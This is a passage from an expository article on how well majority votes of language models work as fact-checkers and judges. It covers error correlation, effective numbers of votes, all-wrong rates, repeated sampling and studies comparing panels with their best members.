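Counting the votes differently wouldn't help either. Suppose half of the ordinary claims and half of the misleading ones are true, and about 90% of a very large panel votes "true". The claim is then either an ordinary true claim or a misleading false one. The ordinary kind is four times as common, so "true" is the best guess, and it is wrong 20% of the time. Doing better would require information other than the votes, such as a sign that the claim belongs to the misleading kind.

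Fortuna and Bertalanič state the general result for voters whose errors on any given claim are independent, as with repeated runs of one model. As such a panel grows, its accuracy approaches the share of claims on which the right verdict is the most likely one. This limit can be lower than a single voter's accuracy. Suppose every voter is always right on the same 40% of claims and right with probability 0.45 on the rest. Each voter then has an accuracy of 0.67, well above one half, but a panel of three scores 0.655, a panel of nine scores 0.627, and a very large panel scores 0.40. Accuracy falls because each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on most claims, so the majority of a very large panel is almost certain to be wrong on them.

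Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced Condorcet's assumptions with ones that allow for misleading evidence, and proved that large groups can still be wrong but do better than small ones. They assume that voters' accuracy on a claim exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The example with 20% misleading claims meets this condition, since voters' accuracy is 0.9 four times as often as it is 0.1. The example with accuracies of 1 and 0.45 violates it, which is why a larger panel does worse there.

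Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently and that they are right more often than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these two assumptions as being in basic tension, since each is plausible but almost never for the same set of claims. Sorting claims into narrower groups, each with the same kind of evidence and the same traps, may well make the remaining errors independent. But some of those groups will then contain the misleading claims, on which the voters are wrong more often than right. Putting all the claims together restores an average accuracy above one half, but the errors are then no longer independent.

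Real claims presumably don't come in two sharply different kinds. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a smoother model. Each voter has a hidden score on each claim, made up of a part that all the voters share and a part of its own, and it errs when the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. If ρ is the correlation between two voters' scores, a majority of unlimited size still errs with probability

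Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, this is 11.7%. Voting therefore removes less than half of a single voter's 20% error rate, even with unlimited voters. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that the same limit applies to the best possible combining rule when true and false claims are equally common.

Li and Hai also let the correlation between voters' errors differ between cases that a panel should approve and cases it should reject. For example, voters might misjudge different true claims but the same false ones. Requiring more votes to approve a claim then blocks fewer false claims than one would expect from the voters' individual error rates, because the false claims that fool one voter tend to fool the rest.

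### How many votes is the panel worth?

The usual measure of shared errors is the phi coefficient, φ, which compares how often two voters are wrong on the same claim with how often this would happen by chance. For two voters with the same error rate α,

φ = (P(both wrong) − α²) / (α(1 − α))

The correlation between two voters' errors, φ, is 0 if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if the voters always fail on the same claims. In the example with 20% misleading claims, each voter is wrong 26% of the time. Two voters are both wrong on 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 17.0% of claims, compared with 6.8% if their errors were independent. This gives φ = 0.1024 / 0.1924, or about 0.53.

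Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that when voters err independently on each given claim, φ equals the variance of their accuracy across claims divided by p(1 − p), where p is now the average accuracy. In that case, φ measures how much the claims differ in difficulty, so it can be high even if the voters don't influence one another.

The φ in this example is a different quantity from the ρ in Li and Hai's model, which describes hidden scores. The two can differ a lot for the same set of answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an average φ of 0.53 and an average ρ of 0.78 on one set of maths problems. Papers often call both "error correlation", so readers have to check which one a figure refers to.

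From φ one can calculate the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent voters whose share of right votes would vary as much from claim to claim as the panel's does. With k independent voters, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/k. If every pair has a correlation of φ, the variance grows to p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, because each voter now also varies together with the other k − 1. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives an equivalent expression for the number of right votes. Setting the two variances equal gives a formula that comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

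effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ = 0.53, three voters are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, nine to 1.7 and a hundred to 1.86. As the number of voters grows, the equivalent number of independent voters approaches 1/φ, which is 1.88 here. Adding voters averages out their private errors but doesn't reduce the shared part. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same limit to panels of judge models, where more judges can't keep adding independent evidence as long as their errors are positively correlated.

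The effective number describes variance, and it is easy to mistake it for a statement about accuracy. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* offers a rough conversion from one to the other, which treats the number of right votes as normally distributed:

P(majority right) ≈ Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/k_eff))

where k_eff is the effective number of votes. For nine voters in the example with misleading claims, it gives 76%, when the true figure is 80%. That is a tolerable error. It does much worse for the voters who are always right on 40% of claims and slightly more often wrong than right on the others. Their φ is only 0.33, so nine of them have 2.5 effective votes, and the conversion gives an accuracy of 72%. The true figure is 63%, which is below the 67% of a single voter. By the effective number, this panel looks better than the one with misleading claims, but voting helps that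 one and harms this one.

φ does limit how much voting can change accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that, for voters of this kind, the accuracy of an unlimited panel differs from that of one voter by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − φ). In the example with misleading claims, this limit is 18 points, and accuracy rises by 6. For the voters with accuracies of 1 and 0.45, the limit is 30 points, and accuracy falls by 27. Voting can therefore make little difference when φ is high, but when φ is low it may raise or lower accuracy by a large amount.

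### The all-wrong rate

A more direct limit comes from the *all-wrong rate*, β, which is the share of claims on which every voter is wrong. Chen shows that any rule that returns one of the voters' verdicts has an accuracy of at most 1 − β, because on those claims it has no correct verdict to return.

When a system's verdict always matches that of at least one member, its accuracy can't exceed the share of claims that at least one member gets right. This ceiling applies to plain votes, weighted votes with positive weights, systems that send each claim to the model most likely to get it right, and debates that end in a verdict some member gave. Chen notes that the idea is older than language models. To reach the ceiling, a rule would have to pick out a correct voter on every claim that has one.

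A system can exceed 1 − β only by returning a verdict that none of its voters gave. The Decision-Maker in PAMAS can do this when it overrules the agents below it. A system that returns "conflicting evidence" when its voters split between "supported" and "refuted" can also do this.

The ceiling also limits how far a panel can improve on its best member. If that member has accuracy a and all voters are wrong on a share β of claims, the greatest possible gain is 1 − β − a, which is the share of claims that the best member gets wrong and at least one other voter gets right. A voting rule must get these claims right without losing too many that the best member had right.

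A small β does not mean that a panel will do well. In the example with misleading claims, β falls as voters join, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them resists the misleading evidence:

| Voters | All-wrong rate β | Ceiling 1 − β | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.853 | 0.783 |
| 5 | 0.118 | 0.882 | 0.795 |
| 9 | 0.077 | 0.923 | 0.799 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 0.800 |

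As the panel grows, the ceiling (the share of claims that at least one voter gets right) rises to 100%, while the majority's accuracy stays at 80%. On a misleading claim, only about one voter in ten is right, so the majority is wrong. Real models show the same gap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%.

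A system may be able to recover some of this gap by using more than the votes. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system on questions where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, so a majority vote would score zero. The system finds where the voters' written reasoning diverges and has another model compare the arguments there. It got about 65% of these questions right on the maths problems in GSM8K. That figure may not carry over to rumours, because checking a step in a calculation is probably easier than deciding which of two web sources to believe.

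### Why comparing pairs of voters is not enough

The accuracies and pairwise correlations of three or more voters are not enough to determine how well they vote as a panel. Chen proves this for β with a small example, which also works for the accuracy of the majority.

Take three voters, each wrong on half of all claims. Any two of them are both wrong on a quarter of claims, exactly as often as chance would predict, so φ is 0 for every pair and the effective number of votes is 3. These facts leave open how often all three fail together:

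| None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong (β) | Majority accuracy | Ceiling 1 − β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 25% | 100% |
| 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

With β = 1/8, the three voters are fully independent, and their majority is no better than a coin toss. In the other panels, any two voters are independent, but the three together are not. With β = 0, the third voter is wrong if exactly one of the other two is wrong, and right otherwise, so either two voters are wrong or none are. With β = 1/4, the third voter is wrong if the other two are both right or both wrong, and right otherwise, so either one voter is wrong or all three are.

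Of the three panels, the one whose members are most often all wrong has the most accurate majority. Each panel averages 1.5 errors per claim, and two errors are enough to make the majority wrong. When exactly two members err, both errors contribute to the wrong result. A single error doesn't change the result, and neither does a third error once two members are wrong. A panel with the same number of errors therefore loses fewer votes when they come singly or in threes than when they come in twos. This is why β and the majority's accuracy can rise together, although a higher β lowers the ceiling.

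Voters who are right half the time are of no practical use, but more accurate voters have the same problem. In what Chen calls a common-shock model, all voters are wrong together on some share of claims and err independently on the rest. Suppose the shared failures affect 15.8% of claims and each voter errs on 12.2% of the others. Each voter then has an accuracy of 0.74, and each pair has a φ of 0.53, the same as in the example with 20% misleading claims. But a majority vote of nine such voters is right on 84.1% of claims, compared with 79.9% in that example.

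The two panels also respond differently to better combining rules. In the common-shock panel, β never falls below 15.8%, and a majority of nine is within a fifth of a percentage point of that limit, so a better rule could gain almost nothing. In the panel with misleading claims, a minority of the nine voters has the right verdict on most of the claims that the majority gets wrong. A system that could recognise when to trust that minority could gain up to about 12 points. Accuracies and pairwise correlations alone are not enough to tell the two panels apart.

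Finding β requires counting the claims on which the whole panel fails, because estimates from pairwise correlations can be far too low for large panels. On one set of maths problems, all 67 of Chen's models failed together on 5.2% of the questions, while a statistical model with a single shared factor predicted only 2.1% from their correlations.

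## How many independent votes do panels of language models contain?

Researchers have measured between 1.4 and 3.8 effective votes in panels of three to 32 language models. In the most detailed measurement, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple found that the votes of nine models from seven companies carried about as much information as two independent votes.

### Nine models on three test sets

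Kohli tested nine models on natural language inference, the task of working out how two short texts relate. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the three test sets, MNLI and SNLI, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. This is almost the same as judging a claim against a source text. In the third, AlphaNLI, the model chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses.

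Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The sample had 1,000 items from each set, divided equally among items with high, medium and low agreement between people.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average φ between two models | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes, out of nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
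| Accuracy of the best member | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy of a simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

On MNLI the nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, and the vote beat that average by 4.5 points. It beat the best member by only 0.2 points, which is too small a lead to distinguish from chance. On the other two sets the best member beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli picked the best member using the same items used for scoring, which slightly inflates its lead, but a lead of 6.5 points on 1,000 items is very unlikely to be due to luck.

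All nine models were right on 290 of the MNLI items, and all nine were wrong on 51, an all-wrong rate (β) of 5.1%. Nine independent models with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one item. A method that always chose the correct verdict when at least one model gave it would be right 94.9% of the time. The majority vote's accuracy was 22.9 points lower, so on nearly a quarter of the items it was wrong even though at least one model was right.

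The models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Their unanimous verdicts were therefore wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas those of nine equally accurate models that erred independently would be wrong only about 0.02% of the time. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies the form of this problem that matters most for misinformation, in which judges without sources all accept the same false claim.

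Removing any one of six models from the panel of nine raised its accuracy on MNLI. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised it by 1.3 points. Panels of five models averaged 1.96 effective votes, and the other four models added only 0.22. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

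### What the simulated panel shows

The simulated panel in the table estimates how well the same nine models would vote if they erred independently. For each model, Kohli counted how often it returned each label when the correct label was entailment, neutral or contradiction, separately for items with high, medium and low agreement among people. The simulation then drew nine votes per item independently from these frequencies and took the most common label, repeating this 10,000 times for each item. This keeps each model's accuracy and typical confusions but removes the models' remaining tendency to fail on the same items. On MNLI, that tendency lowered the panel's accuracy by 22 points.

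This gap depends on how finely the items are grouped by difficulty. On MNLI, difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap with three groups and 13.5% with ten. If every item had its own group, the simulation would reproduce the real votes and the gap would vanish. The gap therefore measures the shared error that disagreement among people does not predict. It doesn't show that the models influence one another, which they had no way to do.

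Kohli also tested whether a better combining rule could recover the loss. The Dawid–Skene method, which works without being given the correct answers, did worse than a plain vote on MNLI (70.7%) and better on AlphaNLI (89.5%), where it closed 10.5% of the gap, the best result for any stable rule. Weighting each vote by the model's accuracy changed almost nothing. A rule that also used the correlations between models closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

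Kohli concludes that correlated votes are the problem and that no weighting scheme can solve it. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes too far. Relying on the best member alone is a weighting scheme that puts all the weight on one voter, and it closes 46% of the gap on SNLI and 33% on AlphaNLI. The accuracy weights that Kohli tested were nearly equal because the models' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 0.64 to 0.72. Correlated errors limited these panels, but on SNLI the plain count also gave too little weight to a good member.

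### Are some of the errors reasonable readings?

Many of these items are ambiguous. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Of the 51 items that every model got wrong, 36 came from the third on which annotators disagreed most, and on 22 of them fewer than half of the annotators chose the "correct" label. On average, 35% of annotators gave the same wrong answer as the panel, so it seems harsh to count all of these answers as errors.

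But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. Kohli shuffled which items each model got wrong within each difficulty group, which preserves the models' error rates and the effect of difficulty. The average φ fell from 0.391 to 0.060 after shuffling, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came close to the real value. On the 179 clearest items, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The shared mistakes also look more like a common bias than a range of defensible readings. In 26 of the 51 cases that every model got wrong, the models answered "contradiction", which is the correct label for only 16.5% of items.

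A comparison with people gives a rough estimate of how many votes are lost to ambiguity. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the human answers to each item and treated them as a panel. These simulated panels had 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, a considerably smaller loss than that of the nine models. The draws are independent once the item is fixed, so the drop from ten votes to about five comes entirely from differences between items.

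Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, dealt with the objection more directly by dropping the single correct label. They compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who did. Suppose 60% of people chose one label, 30% another and 10% the third. If one draws m people at random, the expected squared distance between their label shares and the full human shares is

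(1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²) / m = 0.54 / m

so a panel of models at a distance of 0.27 reflects human opinion about as well as two randomly chosen people. By this measure, 32 models were worth 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. If further models resembled these 32, an unlimited number would be worth only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. When Li and colleagues went back to counting right and wrong answers, the 32 models had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, about the same as Kohli's nine.

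### Newer models and larger pools

Kohli's models are now old, but the result holds for some newer ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, along with three Gemini models and five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The figures below are for 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
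|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate, because its members were the most accurate. The effective number measures how much the votes duplicate one another, so it can't be used to rank panels whose members differ in quality. Adding eight weaker models to the three strongest nearly tripled the effective number but lowered accuracy by almost two points.

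On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences about safe answers, the three strongest models lost their lead in accuracy. The mixed panel scored 71.3% and the panel of the three strongest scored 68.0%, although those three averaged 71% individually. Voting may therefore have made them slightly less accurate, but the study counted ties as errors, which lowers the panel's score.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. If errors become more correlated as models improve, as the table suggests, panels of those models may contain even fewer independent votes. But those models also make fewer errors, and no one has published a measurement of how many independent votes their panels contain.

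Chen's pool is the largest, with 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open-weight models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 5.2% rate at which all 67 failed together comes from just 17 of 330 problems in MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. The 95% interval for this rate, β, is 3.0% to 8.1%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times what a statistical model with one shared factor predicted from the average pairwise correlation, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Using every pairwise correlation instead of the average raised the prediction only from 2.1% to 2.3%.

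The underestimate grows as more models are added to the pool. The prediction is exact for two models, because a pairwise correlation describes a pair completely, but the actual figure rises steadily to 2.5 times the prediction for all 67. Chen found similar failures on a harder set of maths problems, where every model was wrong on 13 of 298. On programming tasks, a smaller group of 18 models all failed on 5 of 63.

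On multiple-choice questions, the models almost never all failed together. At least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 graduate-level science questions. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 questions in the same set, every model failed on the same 10. With only a few options, at least one model in a large pool is likely to pick the right one, even by luck. A verdict on a claim is also a choice among a few labels, so a large fact-checking panel will probably have a low β.

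At least one of the 52 models answered each science question correctly, so a perfect choice among them would have scored 100%, compared with 84.6% for the best single model. To achieve that gain, however, the system has to recognise which model is right. On an easier mix of questions, Chen tested four ways of predicting from the question which of 15 models to trust. The best method captured 9% of the possible gain, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

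### Why models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On HELM, a leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. In an extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

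They used a regression to estimate how much each trait of a pair raises this agreement when the other traits stay the same:

| Trait of the pair | Hugging Face (349 models) | HELM (71 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, accuracy matters far more than a shared company in how similar two models' errors are, so building a panel from the best model of each company may not make its votes more independent. In Kohli's study, such a panel of seven had 1.93 effective votes on MNLI, compared with 2.09 for an average group of seven. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, with a φ of 0.60. In *Agreement Overstates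 Evidence*, too, the stronger models shared errors about as much across companies (0.42) as the Gemini models did among themselves (0.40).

The regression is limited as evidence about fact-checking panels. It concerns whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and a true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer. It also can't show what causes the agreement. Two accurate models may choose the same wrong answers because companies train them on similar data, or because the questions one accurate model gets wrong tend to be hard for others too.

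*Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested one possible cause of correlated errors by training three open-weight models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so this kind of training alone does not seem to explain it.

Wrong labels in the tests may partly explain why more accurate judges have more correlated errors. Suppose two judges err independently on true-or-false items and 2% of the answer key is wrong. A judge that gives the true answer on a mislabeled item is marked wrong, and two good judges will usually both be marked wrong. This alone produces a φ of 0.21 for two judges that are really right 94% of the time, but only 0.01 for two that are right 66% of the time. About 5% wrong labels would be enough to produce the 0.56 measured for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*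 reports that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but that test used the small open-weight models, for which little change would be expected.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated the effect of correlation from that of plain inaccuracy. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and φ is the correlation between these errors, then

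P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent models would have, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. With p₁ = p₂ = 20% and φ = 0.36, the terms are 4.0% and 5.8%, so both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing φ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping φ at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate from 20% to 17% lowers it to 8.0%. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore reduce shared errors as much as a large drop in correlation.

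They applied this to 15 open-weight models on five sets of true and false claims. For each model they used both its yes-or-no answer and a probe, a small classifier that they trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. When both methods were set to accept the same number of claims, two models' answers both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time, and two probes both did so 9.1% of the time. Nearly all of this improvement came from the probes being more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated (0.28) as those of the answers (0.25), so the overlap probably doesn't arise only when a model turns its internal state into an answer.

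### Does it help to choose dissimilar models?

Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared false accepts in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. With one type of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the rate of shared false accepts only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters a great deal, but model family is a poor guide for making that choice.

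Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide in the text that models produce. They collected about 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of responses through a compression program. If two texts have structure in common, the program can store them together in less space than it needs for them separately. With C(x) for the compressed length of a text x, and xy for the two texts joined together, the distance is

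(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Texts can also compress well together just because they use the same characters at similar rates. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the contents of each response, measured the distance again, and removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the new one.

Models that were further apart on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The correlation averaged −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and for similarity of meaning, and about −0.11 to −0.13 with better measures of meaning. This is a weak relationship, but it requires no labelled questions, and it was strong enough to affect voting. Out of all 501,942 possible panels of five, Tieman and Markou took the 200 most dissimilar and compared them with panels whose members were about equally accurate:

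| Per 100 questions | Dissimilar panels | Matched panels |
|---|---|---|
| Average member: correct | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| Majority vote: correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Majority vote: wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Plurality vote: correct | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Plurality vote: wrong | 14.6 | 15.7 |
| Best member: correct | 84.7 | 84.4 |

Under majority vote, the dissimilar panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers, an average reduction of about 1.3 per 100. Part of this comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark on which they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they more often failed to reach a majority. Without that benchmark, the average reduction is about 0.9 per 100.

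Even the dissimilar panels were far less accurate than their best member, which Tieman and Markou picked using a separate set of questions. Under plurality vote, which is a fairer comparison because majority vote leaves many questions unanswered, the panel was still 6.6 points behind. Choosing dissimilar models is therefore mainly useful to someone who has no labelled questions for identifying the best model.

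These panels were at a disadvantage, however, because their members varied widely in accuracy. The best member was 19 percentage points more accurate than the average, and a plain vote lets weak members overrule a strong one. Chen found a similar problem in the 455 possible trios of 15 models. On average, a trio's majority vote was 10 points less accurate than its best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier set.

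Chen then restricted the choice to six models of similar accuracy, between 74% and 86.5%. A vote among three different models now beat a vote among three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. On MATH-500, where the different models shared more errors, the gain was 2.0 points, which was within the noise. Using different models thus seems to help when it lowers accuracy only slightly.

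Li and colleagues found that a panel can sometimes be made both more accurate and more diverse. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The removed models ranked among the six most accurate but duplicated other members, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and a measure of diversity rose by 25% to 56%. They used the correct labels to check each candidate panel, so a user would need labelled claims to repeat the search, and accuracy gains this small could easily disappear on new claims.

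A panel with few effective votes can still beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling e-commerce data, used 21 combinations of models and prompts that amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and a new prompt added less than a new family did. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), however, panels that took the median of several models' scores did not clearly beat their most accurate judge on any of seven tests, even with stronger models.

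## Does asking one model several times improve its verdicts?

Chen found that repeated runs of one model share more errors than different models do. In fact-checking tests, asking one model several times has raised accuracy by a few percentage points at most, and often not at all.

### What repetition can remove

A model's verdict varies between runs partly because of random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to its probability. A setting called *temperature* controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it chooses less likely ones more often.

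*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two models changed their judgement when asked again. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The smaller drop is probably due to small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process each request. A vote over several runs can average out both these differences and the randomness that temperature adds.

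Verdicts also depend on where the evidence appears in the prompt. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, researchers placed the evidence for each claim within up to 16,384 tokens of unrelated text. On one set of claims, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 82% of the time with the evidence alone and 62% with no evidence. With the evidence in the middle of the longest prompt, it was right only 52% of the time, which was worse than having no evidence. With the evidence at the very start or end, its accuracy never fell below 67%. The larger Qwen3-32B was much less sensitive to position. Running a model several times with the passages shuffled and taking a vote can correct an error caused by a single unlucky order.

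### What it cannot remove

If a model gives the wrong verdict in most of its runs, the vote will usually be wrong too. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens on 198 graduate-level science questions, using 64 answers to each. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting reduced the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions, but large gains on a few others raised its overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%. These questions were very hard for such a small model, so voting would probably do harm less often with a good model checking ordinary claims.

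The model's confidence did not help identify the correct runs. Even when a run disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave its chosen option odds of at least 780 million to one over the next most likely one. Comparing runs of the same question, Bahuguna found no sign that the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

Asking repeatedly may correct fewer errors in better models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error "self-consistent" if a model gives the same wrong answer at temperature 0 and in 15 further random runs. They compared nine Llama and Qwen models on science questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs than the smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors.

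*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) supports the same conclusion for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered reworded and reordered versions of financial questions. They were right about nine times in ten. According to figures Bahuguna cites, 60% of their errors were highly consistent across versions, and 77.7% of those were identical in every version. Nearly half of all the errors would therefore have remained after a vote across the versions.

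Asking a model repeatedly can't give it evidence it lacks, either. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o and GLM-4 judge 1,337 claims from memory. Each model answered once at temperature 0, then five times at temperature 1 with a majority vote. Together, the two models gave 1,379 correct and 69 wrong verdicts with single answers, and 1,369 correct and 97 wrong with voting. With either method, they gave no verdict on about 45% of the claims, many of them about local or recent events.

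Providing search results made a much larger difference than asking repeatedly. On 697 of the claims, they raised GPT-4o's correct verdicts from 349 to 493, but also its wrong ones from 33 to 92. Yao and colleagues changed the temperature along with the number of runs, so any difference between one answer and five may partly reflect the temperature.

### Five readings of the same evidence

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test on real misinformation. The test used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, each with a packet of evidence, usually eight passages. Each packet mixed what human annotators had found out about the claim with passages on similar topics written for other claims. The models could not search for anything else, so any difference in their verdicts came from how they read the packet.

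Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, judged each claim once. It then judged each claim five more times, with the passages in a different order each time, and the most common verdict won. The temperature was 0 throughout, so this vote mainly averages out the effect of passage order. The team also tested three larger models and a procedure with several roles, the Tribunal:

| Procedure | Correct, out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
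|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B, asked once | 186 | 3,754 |
| Qwen 9B, vote of five | 196 | 18,678 |
| Qwen 9B, Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| Qwen 9B, asked once, with the Tribunal's verdict replacing its own where there is one | 195 | about 21,000 |
| Qwen 27B, asked once | 156 | 3,824 |
| Gemma 4 31B, asked once | 157 | 3,909 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, asked once | 99 | 3,585 |

The vote corrected 17 verdicts and made 7 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7), but voting used about five times as many tokens. The evidence for a real gain is fairly weak. If voting made no difference on average, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 7 would occur about 6% of the time. The team calculated that a test on 300 claims could reliably detect only gains of 4.6 points or more.

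The five readings agreed on 200 of the 300 claims, so the order of the passages affected at least one reading on a third of them. But voting did not correct most of the model's errors. The single reading gave 110 wrong verdicts, not counting four replies that the software could not use. After the vote, 94 of those verdicts were still wrong, and 81 had the same wrong label as before.

Nearly all of the gain came from refuted claims, where the number of correct verdicts rose from 74 to 83 out of 105. On supported claims it rose only from 72 to 74, and on the other two labels it barely changed.

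### Spending the same budget on a Tribunal

The Tribunal uses about as many tokens as the vote of five, but gives the model a different job in each call. An Advocate looks for the strongest case the evidence allows, and a Challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Both must quote the passages they rely on, and a program checks that the quotations are real. An Auditor then reads the quotations without seeing whether they were offered as support for the claim or as evidence against it.

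The program accepts a finding only if the Auditor interprets it as the proposer did. If all the accepted findings support the same verdict, the Tribunal returns that verdict, which the researchers call a certificate. If the program accepts no findings, the Tribunal abstains.

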